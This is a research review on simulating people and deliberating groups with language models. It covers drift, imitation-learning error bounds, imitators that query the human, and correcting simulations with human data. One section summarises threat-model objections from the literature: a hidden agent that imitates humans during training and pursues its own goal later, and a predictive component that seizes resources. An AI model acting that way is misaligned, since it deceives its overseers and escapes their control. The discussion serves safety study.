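They measured how well each model predicted a speaker's real words, and trained classifiers to judge whether simulated lines sounded like the intended speaker. They also checked whether the meeting covered its agenda, whether speakers attempted a vote, and whether their votes matched what they had said. For one model, training roughly doubled the share of lines that passed as the intended speaker's, from 26% to 51% without tags. For the other two, it raised that share by about half or more.

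Merrill and Srivastava looked for drift by comparing the first 10% of each simulated meeting with the last 10%. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of lines that a classifier attributed to the correct speaker.

| Model | Prompt only | Trained | Prompt only, with tags | Trained, with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | −18 | −5 | −14 | +3 |
| Llama | −4 | −9 | +1 | −3 |
| Qwen | −10 | +10 | −12 | +8 |

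Training reduced the decline for GPT-OSS, reversed it for Qwen and made it slightly worse for Llama. These are averages over only three data sets, and some of the prompt-only figures have standard errors of 10 points or more. The improvements late in a meeting may come from the training format, which always gave the model earlier dialogue before it wrote a line. If so, the start of a meeting, where there is little earlier dialogue, would be less like the training examples.

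A simulated speaker can keep the right voice and still lose track of the argument. The simulation kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of conversation, about 750 words, while the real meetings averaged between about 11,700 and 19,400 words. A simulated board member couldn't reread an objection from the start of the meeting unless someone had repeated it recently.

Human judges shown a real and a simulated excerpt picked the real one 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. But each excerpt had just four turns, too few to show whether a discussion wanders or its speakers forget what was said earlier. Training made the simulated speakers attempt votes much more often, but it didn't consistently make their votes match their earlier comments. None of the measures tests whether a simulation reaches the same decision as the real body, which is what a user would most want to know.

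### Can a model's leaning predict the result?

If simulated groups drift toward the model's own answer, measuring that answer first might help predict where the group will end. Pokharel and Dantu (2026) tried something similar in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*. Three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, then revised their probabilities over five rounds after reading one neighbour's answer.

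In the classical models of opinion change, people move toward an average of each other's views, so no opinion can leave the range in which the group started. The agents' opinions sometimes did. In one run, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's starting value. Pokharel and Dantu therefore added a hidden anchor, a fixed opinion that keeps pulling on the agent:

x(k+1) = x(k) − α[x(k) − y(k)] − β[x(k) − b]

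Here x is the agent's opinion, y is its neighbour's, b is the anchor, and α and β are the strengths of the pulls toward y and b. Suppose three simulated board members start with an average probability of 0.40 of closing the ward, and all have an anchor of 0.80 and a β of 0.34, about the average that Pokharel and Dantu estimated. Their influence on each other cancels out in the average, and the gap to 0.80 shrinks by 34% each round. After five rounds the average is 0.75. If they had started at an average of 0.10, it would be 0.71, so the board's initial views would hardly affect the result.

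Pokharel and Dantu tested the idea by estimating the anchors from two runs of a case and using them to predict each change of opinion in a third. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average change.

| Model | Runs that clearly left the starting range | Score with anchors | Best score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 0.44 | 0.05 |
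| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | −0.94 | 0.13 |

The anchors clearly helped for only one model, and they left more than half of the variation there unexplained. Final opinions fell within the range of the estimated anchors in 60–74% of runs, but the estimates came from those same runs, so this doesn't show that the anchors can predict final opinions.

Anchors would also be hard to find in advance. For Llama, they usually lay well outside the range of the agents' first, independent answers, so asking each agent for its answer before the discussion would have missed them.

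A group can also be right to become more confident than any of its members. If a diagnosis starts out 50% likely and three doctors each have independent evidence that would raise it to 60% on its own, the combined evidence raises it to 77%. Copies of one model that read the same symptoms have no independent evidence, so the same rise in confidence would be a mistake. The anchor equation can't distinguish between these two cases.

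### When the behaviour of a network is predictable

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, had much more success with a simpler task. They placed 1,000 agents, all using the same 7-billion-parameter model, in a social network. Each agent saw a political post and how many of its contacts had shared it, then decided whether to share it. An agent that declined was asked again whenever more of its contacts shared the post.

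They first measured a single agent's behaviour, asking the model 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers. If f(m) is the chance that an agent shares when m of its contacts have done so, the chance that it has shared by the time m reaches M is

1 − [1 − f(1)] × [1 − f(2)] × … × [1 − f(M)]

For example, a 10% chance at each of five exposures gives a total chance of 41%. Using these probabilities, Baumann and Starnini closely predicted how far posts spread in the full simulation, including how many initial sharers it took to set off a large cascade.

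The predictions failed when they left out how many contacts an agent had. An agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts shared at most 1% of the time, while one with 20 among 100 shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that treated these agents alike usually overestimated how easily posts spread. For a post about gun rights on a sparse network, they underestimated it and missed a cascade that reached about 73% of the agents.

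Small errors matter most near a tipping point. If each additional link to a sharer leads on average to g more such links, an error in the measured behaviour grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − g). The factor is 2 when g is 0.5 and 100 when g is 0.99. A simulated board that is close to switching from one majority to another could be just as sensitive, though nobody has measured this.

The success also depends on the agents having no memory. Each agent sees only two counts and a post, so a researcher can measure its response to every situation it will face. In a deliberation, however, participants respond to everything said so far, so almost every situation is new.

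### How much would the same people differ?

None of these comparisons includes an estimate of how much the same human group's decision would vary if it could deliberate again from the same start. Chance affects who speaks first, which example someone remembers and whether a shy member raises an objection. If the variance between such reruns is V, even a perfect simulation would have an expected squared error of 2V against the one discussion that took place, because the simulated and real outcomes would vary independently. Without an estimate of V, we can't tell how much of a simulation's error is due to flaws in the model.

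Nobody can measure V directly, because people who repeat a discussion remember the first one. None of the human studies here brought the same group back to deliberate again from the start. But existing data could put rough limits on V.

The upper limit on V comes from different groups that discuss the same question. *DEBATE* has about 20 groups for each of its seven main topics. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses similar UK assembly data, in which groups of four or five people all discussed the same nine questions. Such groups differ partly by chance and partly because they contain different people, so the variance between them should generally be larger than V. Suppose the groups' final average opinions have a variance of 0.50, and differences in their starting opinions account for 0.30. The remaining 0.20 is a reasonable upper estimate of V because it still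 includes unrecorded differences between people. A perfect simulation could then have an expected squared error of up to twice that, or 0.40. Chance could not explain an error of 0.90, but a simulation with an error of 0.30 might or might not be perfect.

Researchers can estimate a lower limit by asking people the same question twice with no discussion in between. If each person's answers have a variance of 0.40 around their usual view, the average of four people's answers will have a variance of 0.10. This limit is rough, since discussion might make people's answers steadier. Short gaps between the two rounds can also make people look more consistent than they are. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) retested participants after two weeks, and on 108 of 131 survey questions their answers were more stable than the questions' established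 reliability would suggest. Some participants may have remembered their earlier answers.

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two online deliberative polls, one with 6,342 participants in 32 countries and the other with 1,529. Participants were randomly assigned either to deliberate between two surveys or to a control group that only answered the surveys. The researchers ranked the participants in each group from most opposed to most in favour on each question, and compared how much the rankings changed between surveys. The rankings changed more among participants who deliberated than in the control group on 97% of questions in the first poll and 93% in the second.

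This reshuffling doesn't measure V either, because some of it would probably happen again in a rerun, with the same expert making the same argument and convincing the same people. It is still a harder test for simulations than the spread of opinion, since it depends on who changes their mind. The control groups matter for that test too, because their opinions moved closer together between surveys without any discussion. Some of the convergence in any group, human or simulated, may therefore come just from being surveyed twice.

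## Imitators that ask the real person when they are unsure

Nobody can rerun a real deliberation, but a simulation could stop and ask the real person what she would do next. She doesn't have time to answer at every step. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains programs to copy a demonstrator, have studied how much such questions help and when to ask them.

### How one mistake leads to the next

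The simplest kind of imitation, behaviour cloning, trains a program to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. If the demonstrator is a careful driver, the recordings include the car only near the middle of its lane. If the program then steers slightly wrong, the car moves toward the edge of the road. The program has no examples of how to get back from there, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

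*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the classical result on how an imitator's errors accumulate. Suppose the program chooses differently from the demonstrator with probability ε in the situations she meets, and each step carries a penalty of at most 1. Over T steps, the program's expected total penalty can then exceed hers by as much as T²ε. This bound grows with the square of T because a longer run has more chances of a first mistake and more later steps that the mistake can spoil.

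With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, isolated mistakes would make one step wrong on average. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong too, the average is 37. In shorter runs of this kind the quadratic growth is easy to see, since 10 steps give 0.53 wrong steps on average and 20 steps give 1.97, nearly four times as many. Ross and colleagues also cite an example in which the expected number of wrong steps is

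T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

which comes to about 29 here. The formula fits a chain of yes-or-no answers in which one mistake reverses all the later answers until a second mistake reverses them back.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects the expert's advice about situations that the program itself gets into:

1. The expert acts, and the program trains on the record.
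2. The program acts, and the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached.
3. The program trains again on all the answers so far, and step 2 repeats.

After enough rounds, at least one version of the program has an expected extra penalty of at most about uTε over T steps. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the program reaches, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With a 1% error rate, 100 steps and u = 1, the bound is about 1 instead of 100. If the expert needs several steps to recover and u is 5, the bound is about 5. If she can't recover at all, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again.

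Suppose the simulated hospital manager wrongly accepts the ambulance times on day two. If the real manager could read the record of day 40 and reopen the question, the mistake might waste only a few days. It would do far more harm if the simulated manager had already told the staff that the ward was closing. DAgger also needs a program that can learn the expert's answers in all these situations, and a 1% error rate on the real manager's own records doesn't guarantee that the program can.

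### When length matters less, and when it matters more

The quadratic result is a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied the loss normally used to train language models, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded action. With this loss, behaviour cloning need not get worse with length if the program can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and the total reward stays within a fixed range. Under these conditions, asking the expert questions has no general advantage.

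However, no model can represent a person exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token prediction can then multiply the error of the best available model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. The same limitation applies to methods that question the expert but still add up a separate loss for each step.

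Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example in which this happens even with unlimited data. A model uses a single adjustable number for two kinds of text, one common and one that appears in only one out of H runs, where H is the number of tokens in a run. A poor prediction of the rare text adds to the loss at every token, so training adjusts the number to suit the rare text and makes predictions of the common text worse. For a family of simple models, they found a fast algorithm that reduces the worst-case factor from about H to about √H, or from 10,000 to roughly 100 for a run of 10,000 tokens. They also proved, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, that no fast algorithm restricted to that family can do substantially better in general.

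Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) fit this account. Error grew strongly with length under behaviour cloning and less under DAgger. A comparison with earlier work suggested that the growth came mainly from the model's inability to represent the expert rather than from a shortage of data.

Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a robot's arm. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the errors of simple imitators can then grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. For discrete actions such as tokens, errors grow at most polynomially. Robots often commit to several actions at a time, which reduces the compounding, and *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*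 (2026) finds that predicting actions from earlier states reduces it just as well. Ordinary text generation is the milder, discrete case, but the loop that feeds back a blend of tokens may behave more like the continuous one.

Random slips by the expert can also make the amount of data an imitator needs grow exponentially with the length of a run. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a program that should do what the expert would do if she made no slips. If she slips at a fraction η of steps, the number of recorded runs the program needs grows as (1 − η)^−(H+2), where H is the number of steps in a run. With slips at 1% of steps, this factor is 2.8 for runs of 100 steps and about 24,000 for runs of 1,000. If the program can instead ask her about the path it takes itself, the amount of data it needs grows only polynomially, even though her answers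 contain the same slips.

Asking the expert questions can also make up for a weaker model. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, showed that a program that can question the expert needs to represent only how good the results of each action would be, not the expert's exact choices. This is more useful for training a robot than for simulating a person, because two lines of thought can score equally well and still lead to different opinions.

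### Asking only where the hypotheses disagree

DAgger asks about a whole path, which would mean far too many questions for a deliberation that covers decades. AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a confidence threshold instead. The program keeps many hypotheses about how the person behaves, acts alone when the plausible ones agree, and asks the person when they contradict each other. Each answer counts against some of the hypotheses, so questions should become rarer over time. In unfamiliar situations, the program would become more uncertain and ask for help, while an ordinary rollout would continue without checking. Kosoy's proposal is a theoretical model that nobody could feasibly run.

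Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, worked out a related algorithm with proofs. It gives each hypothesis an initial weight and updates the weights only from the person's own choices. At each step, the algorithm does three things:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of themselves and all those ranked above them.
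2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these top hypotheses gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and asks the person with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose the imitator has two top hypotheses about the hospital manager. One gives her a 70% chance of postponing the decision and a 30% chance of closing the ward today, and the other gives 40% and 60%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it postpones 40% of the time, closes the ward 30% of the time, and asks her the remaining 30% of the time. If the first hypothesis is true, the ward closes 39% of the time, including the times she is asked, compared with 30% if she made every decision herself.

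If the true hypothesis is in the top set and the imitator asks with probability θ, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the person were in charge. An action the person would never take therefore has zero probability, so a harmful hypothesis can make the imitator ask more often but can't make it take such an action. In a forum discussion of the work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one commenter suggested using something similar to simulate HCH faithfully.

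### What the bounds guarantee

If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, it stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to a hundredth of w guarantees a probability of at least 99%, but this requires an estimate of w, and Cohen and colleagues have no general method for getting one.

Their bound on questions adds up the cubes of the asking probabilities over an endless run. If N is the number of possible actions, the expected total is at most

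s = N α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The imitator may go on asking forever, but its questions must become rarer because this total is finite. The expected number of questions in the first t steps is then at most s^(1/3) t^(2/3), so the expected share of steps with a question tends to zero.

In Cohen and colleagues' example, the person works for a travel agency and chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three clients, who quit if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses. Over 32,768 steps, it asked the person an average of about 487 questions, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Only about three-eighths of the steps required a recommendation, so it asked about roughly 4% of the real decisions.

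The proved bound is far weaker than this performance. If all the hypotheses in the example start with equal weight, the bound doesn't improve on asking at every step until about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps have passed.

The guarantee about rare events has the same weakness. If an event would be sufficiently unlikely with the person in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator, but the bound on its probability with the imitator falls extremely slowly as the event becomes rarer. For a run of 100 steps with two possible actions, α = 0.01, and a true hypothesis that starts with nearly all the weight, the bound drops below 100% only for events that would have a chance of less than about 1 in 10^3,900 with the person in charge. The theorems therefore show that such an imitator can exist, but not that anyone could rely on one for a run of practical length.

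Previous guarantees assumed that the program could practise on many fresh copies of the task, while this one allows for a world that never restarts. That matters when the program questions a real person, because she remembers what it asked her before.

### The assumptions after ten simulated years

All these guarantees require the truth to be among the hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, because a computer model never matches a person exactly. Suppose the manager favours closing on half of her decisions, but the only two hypotheses are 60% and 80%. At first the imitator asks on 20% of decisions. With α at 0.001, about 34 answers are typically enough to remove the 80% hypothesis. The imitator then stops asking after about 170 decisions, because only one hypothesis is left, and its estimate stays ten percentage points too high.

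Over ten simulated years, the true hypothesis would also have to describe how a decade of this deliberation would change her, and no record of her contains anything like that. A wide enough set of hypotheses might make different predictions about year ten, which would lead the imitator to ask her, but only if someone had included the right possibilities.

The second assumption is that the person can answer from the state the simulation has reached. An expert driver can look at a badly placed car and say which way to steer, but a simulation that writes 1,000 words a day produces about 3.7 million words in ten years. At 250 words a minute, the manager would need about 240 hours, or six working weeks, to read them before she could answer. A summary would save time but leave out whatever the model had failed to notice. Even after reading everything, she might answer as she would today, without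 the changes that ten years of thought would have made.

A person asked to continue thoughts she never had might be a less reliable guide for the imitator. Language models that teach other models show a mild form of this problem. In *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), two large models acted as teachers for a small one. The longer the text, the more a teacher's predictions on the student's writing differed from its predictions on its own writing, and the study concludes that the teacher becomes a less reliable guide. Cohen and colleagues' strongest bounds also require the person to respond in the same way whether she or the imitator took the earlier steps, but a real manager might disown a conclusion the imitator reached in simulated year three.

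The third assumption is that her answer reflects her real thinking. Lemmer and Corso, in *Evaluating and Improving Interactions with Hazy Oracles*, point out that AI systems often treat human input as flawless even though it may be ambiguous, and suggest asking people to rephrase. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm can handle answers that vary at random, since its hypotheses give probabilities, but it can't correct for a question that itself changes her answer. After reading ten years of fluent argument for closing the ward, she might agree with a view she wouldn't have reached herself, and the imitator would treat her agreement as evidence that its hypotheses were right.

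### The argument that imitation is safe

An imitator could be inaccurate and still be safe. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced programs trained to imitate people probably wouldn't cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A program that gained such control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation of a person, whereas training makes an advanced imitator harder to tell apart from a person.

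Most of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter answer assume that some part of the program could take over its behaviour. They come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and his co-authors.

| Raised by | Objection | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Good prediction requires choices about what to attend to, and the part that makes them would seize resources to predict better | That part has only ever affected its own computation, so it has no reason to adopt a more complex picture in which it can affect the world |
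| Christiano | The program may suspect that intelligent beings are generating its data and copy the harmful "mistakes" they insert | A hypothesis that produces the same data without those beings is simpler |
| Krueger | "Do this optimally" is a simpler rule than "do this as a human would" | The data as a whole clearly come from people, who don't plan optimally |
| Branwen | Given the start of a story about an AI takeover, the program might act it out | It would imitate a human author, who couldn't write a plan that works in reality |
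| Yudkowsky | A program that imitates planning must contain a planner | That planner works out what a person would do, and nothing carries out plans of its own |
| Hubinger and co-authors | A hidden agent could imitate people during training and pursue its own goal later | It has little reason to expect a later, and training would replace it with something simpler |

Cohen and Hutter admit that the last part of their reply to Hubinger isn't decisive, because it depends on how the network is built. They also limit their conclusion to imitators, and think highly competent agents that plan over the long term are a serious danger.

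The basic argument is persuasive for a program that stays close to human behaviour, but a long rollout may drift away from it. The records also contain nobody who has deliberated for a thousand years, so they are weaker evidence about what such a person would do. People also keep learning as they work, and a fixed imitator may not reproduce years of learning. If its developers let it go on learning by other means, it is no longer purely an imitator and the argument doesn't apply directly. Avoiding extinction is also a very low standard for an adviser, since a simulated manager who wrongly favours closing the ward on 75% of days would still meet it.

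### Errors that every hypothesis shares

Disagreement between hypotheses plays the same role as the spread of a weather ensemble, but it can also expose a fault that only some of the hypotheses have, because they differ in the rule that leads from one step to the next, not just in where they start. Cohen and colleagues mention an earlier system that handed control to the expert when several trained imitators disagreed enough.

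Neither measure can detect an error that all the hypotheses share. Hypothesis i's prediction is p + c + dᵢ, where p is the true probability, c is the shared error and dᵢ is the hypothesis's own error. The difference between the predictions of hypotheses i and j is then dᵢ − dⱼ, so the shared error cancels, however large it is.

The hypotheses are likely to share errors if they are language models trained on much the same text. Adding another language model as a checker might not help, since *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) notes that such checkers in robotics are poorly calibrated and tend to accept plausible but wrong actions. Timing the corrections better may not help much either. In the persona experiments, corrections made when drift was detected did no better overall than corrections made on a fixed schedule.

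Forecasters find shared errors with the spread test, which compares the ensemble's disagreement with its actual errors. An imitator that asks mainly where its hypotheses disagree gets few answers for testing the cases where they agree. Suppose five hypotheses put the manager's chance of closing the ward between 78% and 82%, but the real figure is 50%. The imitator asks on only 4% of decisions, so it needs about 625 decisions to collect 25 answers. About 12 or 13 of those answers will favour closing, while the hypotheses predict about 20. A person who compared the two numbers would suspect a fault, but the algorithm can only give more weight to the 78% hypothesis and ask less often.

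## What regular correction by real people would require

An imitator that queries people only when its uncertainty is high can stop querying while it is still wrong. This is a reason to correct it on a fixed schedule, as weather centres do with their forecasts. No one seems to have published a version of that cycle for simulated deliberation, so the design below is an inference, though most of its parts have precedents in simulations of crowds, epidemics and travellers, and in statistical methods that correct simulated survey answers.

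### A state that two people can both report

The simulated hospital manager's state is a long text, so comparing her with the real manager requires both to fill in the same short record. It could include each manager's position on a scale from 1 (definitely keep the ward) to 7 (definitely close it), their reasons with a weight for each, and their confidence, stated as the chance of holding the same position in a month.

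Corrections need to include people's reasons as well as their positions. Two managers may both be at 5, one because the ward loses money and the other because its only anaesthetist is retiring. Their positions will differ once the hospital finds another anaesthetist.

Epidemic modellers also simulate more detail than they can observe. Liang, Hauck and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Based Generative Data Assimilation for Integrating Aggregated Surveillance Data into Agent-Based Models*, simulated individual people but corrected the simulation with counts of infected and resistant people in each district. After each correction, their program changed the disease status of randomly chosen people until every district had the right totals. This can't recover who was infected, because many arrangements of individuals fit the same totals. Many trains of thought would likewise fit one record of the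 manager's position and reasons. Once someone has corrected that record, the text also has to change to match it, which is much harder than changing a simulated person's disease status.

### Asking for the next step

At each check, the real manager would read the transcript so far, write down what she would think or do next, and fill in the record. She would do this before seeing the simulated next step, because otherwise she would be approving that step rather than supplying an observation. Her answer would then be compared with the simulated one. If she puts herself at 3 where the simulation has 5, the innovation is −2. She might also write that she would call a paramedic, which the simulated manager had not considered.

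Her answer also has to describe the right moment. Hendrickx, Arcucci and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting public opinion trends through Bayesian data assimilation*, faced this problem when combining two measures of opinion before the Brexit referendum. They treated tweets as the forecast and 97 opinion polls as the observations, and merged them with a Kalman gain. Day by day, the two series were practically uncorrelated. The correlation peaked at only about 0.25, when they shifted one series by 16 days. They assumed that tweets ran 14 days ahead of opinion and polls two days behind it.

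Such a shift would not fix the manager's answers, because she has only read about the years of thought that the simulation is meant to follow.

### How much her own answers vary

The gain depends on R, the variance of the observation's error. For a person, R is how much her answer would vary if someone asked her again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about the same six moral dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, one person would die so that five could live, and participants rated the act on a seven-point scale. They changed 49% of their ratings, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other.

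These results give a rough value for R. The changed ratings moved by 1.93 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.28, so the mean squared change over all ratings, including the unchanged ones, was about 2.6. If both answers vary independently around a settled view, each contributes half of that, which makes R about 1.3. R may well be smaller for a manager judging her own hospital, because her view is likely to be steadier than a stranger's view of a trolley problem.

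Some of those changes may not have been errors. A person who thinks of a good reason to change her mind should change it, and a faithful simulation should follow her. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this distinction and brought participants back a third time to investigate it. In this design, the manager would give her reasons on both occasions, and only changes without a new reason would count toward R.

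The forecast's variance is harder to estimate. Weather centres use the spread of an ensemble, but measuring how far repeated runs of the same simulation differ would underestimate the variance here. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents from the attributes of real people in a European survey and compared their answers with the real ones on 15 attitude questions. The variation between repeated runs was only 12% of the human variation that the attributes left unexplained. Suppose the forecast's true variance is 1 and R is also 1, so the gain should be 0.5. If the variance is estimated from reruns as 0.12, the calculated gain is 0.11, and data from the real person barely corrects the simulation. The ensemble would need different descriptions of the person as well as different random draws.

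### Overwrite, blend or select

The simplest update replaces the simulated manager's step with the real manager's, which is a gain of 1. This loses little accuracy. If error grows by 10% per simulated day, R is 1 and a check comes every eight days, the variance just before each check settles at 4.6, compared with 3.6 for the best possible gain.

With that best gain of 0.78, blending would move the simulated position from 5 to about 3.4 when she answers 3. But the transcript can't be blended the same way, because no sentence is 78% of the way from accepting the ambulance times to telephoning a paramedic. A language model could rewrite the transcript to suit a position of 3.4, though that would add another step where the model's own habits could affect the simulation.

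Overwriting the latest step with her answer would still leave 40 days of argument for closing the ward before it, and the model would reread all of it before writing the next day. A weather centre, by contrast, replaces the whole state. The nearest equivalent here would be to go back to the previous check and rewrite the days since then so that they lead to her answer.

A third method, the particle filter, runs many versions of the simulation and compares each with the observation. It copies the versions that match well and drops the rest, without editing any of them. Suppose three versions of the manager give 3, 5 and 6, and the real manager answers 4. If R is 1 and the error is bell-shaped, the first two versions each get 45% of the weight and the third gets 10%.

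In *Simulating Crowds in Real Time with Agent-Based Modelling and a Particle Filter*, Malleson, Minors and colleagues (2019) tried regular correction on simulated people crossing a station concourse. Ten runs were enough to follow ten people, but following 40 with similar accuracy took about 10,000 runs, because each extra person made it less likely that any one run had everybody in the right place. Sometimes the filter kept only copies of a single run, so the team added random noise to make them differ. The observations came from another run of the same model, which is easier to follow than a real crowd.

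The same growth would limit a simulated deliberation. If a run has an even chance of matching the manager on each of ten independent reasons, about one run in 1,000 matches on all ten. With 20 reasons, about one in a million does, so selecting matching runs is practical only when the record is short.

### Correcting the habit as well as the position

If reassuring figures shift the model's position too much, correcting that position every eight days doesn't remove the tendency. Liang and colleagues tested the equivalent fault in a simulated epidemic among 4,000 people. They started with infection and recovery rates that were mostly too high and supplied observations for 30 steps. When they corrected only the number of people infected, the simulation followed the outbreak until the observations stopped, then quickly diverged from it. When they also used the observations to correct the rates,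 the totals stayed accurate up to step 100, although the local details drifted. The "real" outbreak was itself a simulation, so their model had the right structure and only its rates were wrong.

With language models, corrections could adjust the persona. The closest precedent is *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior*, in which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated 15 real people who chose between an expressway and a local road over 160 rounds. After each round, a second language model checked the last eight rounds for wrong predictions and proposed several edits to each persona. The program tested every edit and adopted the best one if it beat the current persona. It then merged the result with a description drawn from a longer record, so that a few unusual choices wouldn't change the persona too much.

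The team calibrated the personas on the first 80 rounds and tested them on the last 80. The personas predicted both individual choices and traffic better than earlier methods that used language models. Some of the people had changed a great deal by then. One took the local road 90% of the time early in the experiment and 40% later on.

This is nearly a complete assimilation cycle, but for a much easier problem. The travellers faced the same two options every round, so each choice was a new observation of the same habit, whereas a deliberation seldom returns to exactly the same question. The accuracy score was also calculated with each traveller's past experience as given, so it tests single steps.

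### What a simulated century would cost

The formula for the longest safe interval between weather observations also gives the interval between checks. If error grows by 10% per simulated day, R is 1 and the tolerated variance is 4, a check is due every eight simulated days. The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the rate for a deliberation. At that rate, a simulated century of about 36,500 days would need about 4,560 checks, which would take 12.5 years at one check per real day.

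The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Days between checks | Checks per century | Years at one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 | 4,560 | 12.5 |
| Error grows 5% a day | 16 | 2,280 | 6.2 |
| Error grows 20% a day | 4 | 9,130 | 25 |
| Tolerated variance of 16 | 14 | 2,610 | 7.1 |
| Tolerated variance of 1 | 3 | 12,170 | 33 |
| Overwriting instead of the best gain | 7 | 5,210 | 14.3 |
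| The model also adds a variance of 0.1 a day | 6 | 6,080 | 16.7 |

If errors grow twice as fast, people must correct the simulation twice as often. Making the tolerance four times as large reduces the number of corrections by only 43%, because the interval between corrections depends on the logarithm of the tolerance. Finding a model whose errors grow slowly therefore helps far more than accepting a less accurate result.

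The tolerance of 4 is already generous. It allows a typical error of two points on the seven-point scale, while two answers picked at random would typically differ by 2.8 points. Limiting the typical error to one point would take 33 years of checks.

At one check a day, the simulation runs only eight times as fast as the person it simulates, so she is 12.5 years older by the end of the simulated century. At 1,000 words per simulated day, the new text at each check takes about half an hour to read. Ten checks a day would shorten the total to 15 months, but by then her answers would come from someone who had spent those months doing little besides reading about a simulated version of herself. Sharing the checks among several people wouldn't avoid the heavy reading, because each of them would first have to learn the whole history.

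The checks could at least provide an estimate of how fast the error grows. Suppose the manager's position overwrites the simulated one every eight days, the error variance of her answers (R) is 1, and the innovations, the differences between her answers and the simulation's forecasts, have a variance of 9. Subtracting R leaves a forecast variance of 8. Each check resets that variance to 1, so the standard deviation of the error must be growing by about 14% a day, and the next checks should come every five days. This assumes that the model adds no error of its own and that her answers are independent of the simulation's errors.

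### Correcting model answers with a few human ones

Survey researchers already use real people's answers to correct simulated ones, and their method shows how much the simulation contributes after the correction. In prediction-powered inference, a model predicts the answers of a large population, and a small sample of that population also answers directly. Researchers then adjust the prediction for the whole population by the average gap between the sample's real and predicted answers. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of a hospital's staff support closing a ward, and that 62% of a sample of 100 staff do. If only 50% of the sample actually support it, the model's prediction for the sample was 12 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the whole staff is 48%.

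In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) added a weight λ that works roughly like one minus the gain. At 0 the estimate ignores the model, and at 1 it uses the model's predictions in full. They tested four ways of simulating answers to three questions, about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Uncorrected, these methods missed the true averages by 35% to 86% on average. With 100 human answers and the best λ, they missed by 3% to 5%. With λ fixed at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the human answers alone, a loss equivalent to discarding at least a third of the sample. They also found that most human answers were more useful for correction than for training the model.

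Most of the accuracy came from the people, since adding the simulation helped no more than surveying 7% more respondents would have, averaged over the three questions. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys. The best language-model predictions helped as much as 2.6% to 2.8% more respondents would have, compared with 7% to 12% for conventional statistical models trained on survey answers. Wei and Zhu conclude that AI predictions can augment surveys but not replace them.

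That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to need fewer people at each check. It matters less for the period between checks. The reason to run a long simulation is to cover that period, and a survey at a single moment doesn't test it.

For a simulated public, each check also needs enough people. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six language models with the World Values Survey. One real respondent was closer to the population's average than the synthetic data was in 47.5% of cases, the average of two respondents in 60.8%, and the average of 16 in over 86%. A check with 16 people would therefore usually be more accurate than the simulation, and 4,560 such checks would need about 73,000 answers. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) turns this comparison into a measure of how many real people's answers a model can replace. A planner could estimate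 that number before deciding how many people to ask.

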